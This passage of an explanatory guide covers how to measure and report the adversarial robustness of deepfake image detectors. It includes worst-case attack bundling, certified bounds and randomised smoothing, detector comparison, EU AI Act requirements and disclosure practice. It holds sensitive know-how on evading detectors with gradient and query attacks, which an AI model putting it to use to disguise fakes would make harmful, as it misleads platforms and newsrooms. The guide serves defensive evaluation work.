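Frames from one video and several crops of one picture cause the same problem. When r is unknown, the assessor can draw whole groups at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many groups as the original, and recalculate the success rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the success rates gives an interval that accounts for the grouping.

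A universal perturbation makes the same change to every image, so testing more images shows how well that one change works but not how much the result would vary with another. To measure that variation, the assessor has to build the perturbation several times from different training images.

Detectors can be linked in the same way. Mamede and colleagues measured transfer between 3,540 pairs of detectors, but these pairs came from only 60 detectors, each appearing in 118 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would make the averages look far too precise. They therefore removed one detector at a time, along with all its pairs, and used the variation in the results to estimate the uncertainty.

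When two attacks use the same images, the assessor can compare them more precisely by counting the images that only one of them flips. Suppose a second attack flips 600 of the 900 fakes, the first flips 40 that the second doesn't, and the second flips 10 that the first doesn't. The first attack's success rate is then 3.3 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of 1.5. This makes it clearly stronger on images of this kind, even though the second attack's interval, 63.5% to 69.7%, overlaps with the first's.

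## Combining the results into an assessment of one detector

A weak attack can flip images that a stronger one misses, so reporting only the strongest attack's success rate can understate the detector's vulnerability. The usual solution is to count an image as flipped if any attack in the set flips it.

### The worst case for each image

The detector in the earlier example catches 900 of 1,000 fakes. Suppose an assessor with full access runs three attacks on those 900 at a budget of 8/255. The last column counts the fakes that no attack higher in the table had flipped.

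| Attack | Fakes flipped | ASR | New flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on the raw margin | 630 | 70% | 630 |
| FAB | 585 | 65% | 60 |
| Square Attack | 270 | 30% | 30 |
| Any of the three | 720 | 80% | – |

The three attacks have an average success rate of 55%, but together they flip 80% of the fakes. Square Attack has a low success rate alone, but it flips 30 fakes that both gradient attacks miss. Croce and Hein combined attacks in AutoAttack partly because two attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) described the idea early on, calling it "attack bundling". In its extreme example, two attacks each flip half the images and together flip all of them.

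The gain is often smaller in practice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends taking the worst case across attacks for each image, but notes that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same result.

The right success rate depends on whether the attacker can check the result before using the image. Someone with a copy of the detector can try all three attacks and upload whichever image worked, so the relevant rate is 80%. Someone who has to pick one attack without testing it would succeed 55% of the time on average, or 70% if they know that Auto-PGD usually works best. The surrogate study by Mamede and colleagues shows the same distinction, with average success rates of 7% and 20% and a worst case of 64%.

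Adding an attack cannot lower the worst-case rate, so the assessor has to report which attacks were in the set and how long each ran. If the detector's answers vary at random, repeated attempts will also flip some labels by chance. The assessor can exclude most of these flips by submitting each successful file again and counting only the second answer.

Results for different levels of access belong in separate rows. If the assessor merged the 80% for full access with the results of a surrogate-only test, the combined rate would still be at least 80%, and a reader could not tell how much danger an outsider poses. Eddoubi and colleagues list the attacker's access and the surrogates used for every experiment in RAID. An attacker with full access can also use every weaker method, so the full-access row should include any image that the other tests flip.

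### What a success rate proves

Each of the 720 altered files proves that a change within the budget can flip that image's label, and anyone with the detector can verify it. The other 180 fakes may be robust, or a better attack might flip them. The true share of these 900 images that can be flipped at 8/255 is therefore between 80% and 100%.

Attacks give a lower bound on a detector's vulnerability, so they can show that it is vulnerable but not that it is robust, since a stronger attack might still succeed. This uncertainty hardly matters when the attacks already leave accuracy near zero. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* reports that attacks reduced the accuracy of all 20 deepfake detectors it tested to below 2%, so a stronger attack could lower it by less than two more percentage points.

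Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that the wording of a claim determines what evidence can refute it. One successful attack disproves the claim that no change within 4/255 can flip a particular image's label, but not a claim of 90% robust accuracy, which allows for some failures.

Jung and Szyller also object that such averages hide the images that are easiest to attack. To create such cases, they selected training images that seemed close to the decision boundary, gave them wrong labels and trained a network on them. They then attacked the network to restore the original labels. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of images at 8/255, but the attack on the mislabeled images succeeded on 91.1% of those whose wrong labels the network had learned.

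The 91.1% applies to images chosen and mislabelled to be weak points, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary pictures. The method also requires retraining, so it can't be used on a finished product. An assessor can address the same concern by reporting the smallest changes that flip a label. In the example, Auto-PGD flips the labels of 90 of the 900 fakes with changes of only 1/255.

### Certificates and the upper bound

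An upper bound on vulnerability requires proof that no change within the budget can flip an image's label. If someone could prove this for 100 of the 900 fakes, an attacker could flip at most 800, or 89%. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the detector labels correctly and that have a certificate.

One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce. The two-pixel detector has the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.9. With a budget of 0.1, an attack on a fake at (0.9, 0.3) can move the first pixel between 0.8 and 1.0 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible margin is 2.4 + 0.8 − 2.9 = 0.3, which is still positive, so no attack within the budget can succeed.

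The calculation is exact for this detector. In a deep network, it overestimates the possible change because it treats the values in each layer as if they could all reach their extremes together, and the error grows from layer to layer. Developers therefore usually have to train a network specifically for certification.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show how tight the bounds can be for such networks. They used a verifier that combines bounds with a systematic search. The table compares two of their certified CIFAR-10 networks with an adversarially trained network of the same design.

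| Network and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for certification, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Trained for certification, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |

In the second row, attacks and proofs together place the network's true robust accuracy between 35.8% and 36.7%. Getting a range this narrow meant accepting a network that mislabels almost half of the clean images. The adversarially trained network does better under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For a detector not trained for certification, an assessor should expect an upper bound close to 100% on the error rate under attack.

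Networks tested only with attacks also reach higher accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 networks with 27–64% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 82–94% clean accuracy.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, asks the network to label each copy and returns the majority label. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give the guarantee: if the network gives the majority label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change with an l2 size below

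R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "fake". With p = 0.9, the radius would be 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Because the 10,000 copies are a sample, the certificate has to use a lower estimate of p, about 0.89 for 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to 0.31. Even if the network labelled all 10,000 copies "fake", the radius would be only 0.80.

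These radii are small compared with the budgets in the example specification. A change of 8/255 to all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image has an l2 size of 12.2. A change of only 1/255 to every value has an l2 size of 1.52, so a certificate with a radius of 0.80 doesn't cover it.

Sun and colleagues choose the amount of noise separately for each image. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 60.6% at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so these percentages may not carry over to a two-class detector, but they show how quickly certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. The method is also slow. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies took 14 seconds per image on one graphics processor, and theirs took 23.

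Smoothing a finished detector does not certify the detector itself, because the guarantee applies only to the majority vote. The vote may also perform badly, since *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply if the network has not trained on noisy images. The problem could be worse for fake-image detectors, because noise with a standard deviation of 64 steps out of 255 would hide the faint traces that many of them rely on.

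Certified accuracy and robustness measured by attacks should also be calculated over the same set of inputs. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), certified accuracy was up to 30 points below the robustness measured by attacks. Part of that gap exists only because the attack tests counted just the inputs that the system labelled correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy counted all inputs.

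A certificate guarantees that small changes to an image won't alter its label, but the label may still be wrong. For example, a detector that labels every image "real" would receive perfect certificates without detecting any fakes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that an adversarial example can also receive a certificate. A fake that an attacker has pushed well past the decision boundary could therefore have a certified "real" label.

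Some researchers use "certificate" in a weaker sense. The certificates in *Certification of Real Images* come with an error rate that the researchers measured partly against attackers with limited computing power and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The rate could be higher against a stronger attacker.

### Comparing two detectors

Suppose the owner is considering replacing the example detector, A, with another, B. The assessor sets each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on the same separate set of photographs, then attacks both using the same 1,000 fakes and the same budget. If B's false positive rate were set to 1% instead, its higher threshold would make the fakes easier to flip, even if its network were no weaker than A's.

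Testing both detectors with equal effort is harder. The attack success rate against Detector A rose from 70% to 80% when the assessor added two more attacks, so an equally vulnerable detector tested only with Auto-PGD could look 10 points more robust. The assessor should use the same attacks and settings on both detectors, and also spend the same amount of time adapting attacks to each design.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against concluding that A is more robust to one attack and B to another, which is especially unhelpful if one of the attacks is weak. Using the worst case for each image gives a single comparison. Suppose it produces these counts:

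| Under attack | B catches the fake | B misses the fake |
|---|---|---|
| A catches the fake | 120 | 60 |
| A misses the fake | 120 | 700 |

A still catches 180 fakes and B catches 240. McNemar's test compares them using only the fakes that one detector catches and the other misses, of which there are also 180. If A and B were equally robust, each would catch about 90 of these, and chance would keep B's count between 77 and 103 in about 19 tests out of 20. B catches 120, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. B's advantage is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

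The comparison uses all 1,000 fakes, which suits an owner who wants to know how many will get past the detector. The assessor can also repeat it with only the fakes that both detectors catch before any attack.

Comparing the detectors at four budgets and in both directions takes eight tests, which makes it more likely that a difference will appear significant by chance. Mamede and colleagues used Holm's procedure to correct for this across 19 tests. With eight tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one is not below its threshold.

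### What the rates mean for a platform

An attack success rate (ASR) describes only the fakes that someone attacks, so its effect on a platform depends on how many fakes are attacked. Suppose users upload 1,000 fakes, 100 of which attackers have altered. Without the attacks, the detector would catch 900 fakes, including 90 of those 100. At an ASR of 80%, 72 of those 90 now escape. The detector therefore catches 828 fakes, and its detection rate falls from 90% to 82.8%.

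If attackers alter a share a of the fakes, the detection rate is

0.9 × (1 − 0.8a)

The detector also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 genuine pictures, or 4,950.

| Share of fakes attacked | Additional fakes that escape | Detection rate | Share of flagged pictures that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90.0% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 72 | 82.8% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 360 | 54.0% | 9.8% |
| 100% | 720 | 18.0% | 3.5% |

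A platform that sees mostly careless fakes could still find the detector useful if it has enough staff to review several thousand false alarms. The bottom row is more relevant to a newsroom checking one suspicious picture from a skilled source.

The calculation assumes that attackers have full access, that the platform doesn't compress the pictures, and that the altered fakes are otherwise typical. If the attackers had only a surrogate and their attacks had an ASR of 18%, about 16 additional fakes would escape instead of 72. But attackers may put the most effort into the most harmful fakes, so the number that escape can understate the damage.

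Attacks on genuine photographs barely affect the totals. If someone alters 100 photographs and flips the label on 24% of the 95 that the detector would have labelled correctly, the platform gets about 23 false alarms on top of the usual 4,950. Each of those 23 could still discredit an authentic picture.

### What official guidance asks for

The most direct legal source is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk), which requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, their security measures must address adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or specify any attack or pixel budget.

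Article 15 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It is currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the law's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU postponed the deadlines partly because the technical standards were late. Standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

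Some image detectors fall under Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page, this covers tools that police use to check whether image evidence is authentic or a deepfake. It doesn't cover tools that only sort child abuse material into groups such as "new" and "deepfake" without judging its reliability as evidence. The same detector could therefore be high-risk in one police department and not in another, depending on its intended use.

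*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The law requires resilience but doesn't specify how an assessor should measure it.

Governments and companies use an older scheme, Common Criteria, to evaluate the security of products such as smartcards. The scheme provides a way to describe how difficult an attack is. ISO/IEC (2022) explains how the 2022 international standards 15408 and 18045 continue the scheme, and it distinguishes attack-based from specification-based evaluation. Testing a detector with real attacks is closer to attack-based evaluation.

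The scheme's evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), is the basis for rating "attack potential". Ruiz Gualda's *The public domain* (2009) lists the five factors in the rating and explains that developers use it to state how capable an attacker they expect, and evaluators then test whether the product resists an attacker of that level. The table applies the factors to two attackers in the example.

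| Factor | Attacker with full access | Attacker who sees only labels |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A few days to adapt the software | A few days, plus up to 1,000 uploads per image |
| Expertise | Can adapt public attack software | Can adapt public attack software |
| Knowledge of the target | All parameters and the threshold | None beyond the labels |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited private attempts | Until the operator blocks the account |
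| Equipment | One graphics processor | An ordinary computer and an account |

EURO MILS's *Addendum to CEM* describes the general methodology as technology-independent and adapts the five factors to one kind of secure computer system. For smartcards, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) also covers samples with known secrets. The closest equivalent for a detector might be a leaked copy or an earlier version that the maker published. An attack-potential rating is useful alongside an attack's success rate because it describes what the attack requires.

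### The completed assessment

The table below gives invented results for the detector that caught 900 fakes, tested under the example specification. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the budget is 8/255 unless a row states otherwise.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Clean performance | Catches 900 of 1,000 fakes; wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 photographs |
| Fake to real, full access | 720 of 900 flipped by at least one of three attacks: 80% (77–82%) |
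| Fake to real, labels only | 225 of 900 within 1,000 queries: 25% (22–28%) |
| Fake to real, surrogate only | 162 of 900 with one averaged attack: 18% (16–21%) |
| Real to fake, full access | 228 of 950: 24% (21–27%) |
| Real to fake, labels only | 57 of 950 within 1,000 queries: 6% (5–8%) |
| Real to fake, surrogate only | 38 of 950: 4% (3–5%) |
| Smallest changes | Auto-PGD flips 90 of 900 fakes at 1/255 |
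| After simulated platform processing | Catches 800 of 1,000 unattacked fakes; full-access attack flips 400 of those 800 (50%) |
| Checks on the attacks | With no budget, Auto-PGD flips every fake; extra steps and restarts add no flips to the 720 |
| Upper bound | No certificates, so the full-access rate for these fakes could be as high as 100% |
| Not tested | Logos and text overlays, cropping or blurring by the attacker, tampering with training data |

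A verdict for readers without technical training might say:

The detector catches nine in ten ordinary fakes and wrongly flags one in 20 genuine photographs. An attacker with a copy of it can disguise at least eight in ten of the fakes it would normally catch, and one who sees only its answers can disguise at least a quarter of them if the operator allows 1,000 attempts per picture. The detector can help staff decide which uploads to review first, but neither its "real" label nor its "fake" label is enough to prove whether a picture is authentic.

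The assessor should send the maker enough detail to reproduce the failures: the original and altered files, their scores, the attack code and settings, the random seeds, the surrogates and the exact version of the detector. They can agree on a date for publishing the results, though a fix may take longer than an ordinary software patch because it could require retraining the detector and testing it again in full.

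The public version can include the completed table, the verdict, the test date and the detector's version. It should leave out working altered images, reusable perturbations, code tuned to this detector, and the names of the surrogates that worked best, because these would make an attack easier. If the detector issues certificates, the public version should also leave out their radii. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can learn from certificates where adversarial examples can and cannot be, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access.

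Withholding these details makes it harder for other researchers to check the results. Mamede and colleagues released 240,000 attacked images so that others could reproduce and extend their work. Eddoubi and colleagues, however, kept images built to attack a single detector out of RAID. If the detector is a product in use, the assessor can give the full files to an independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them.
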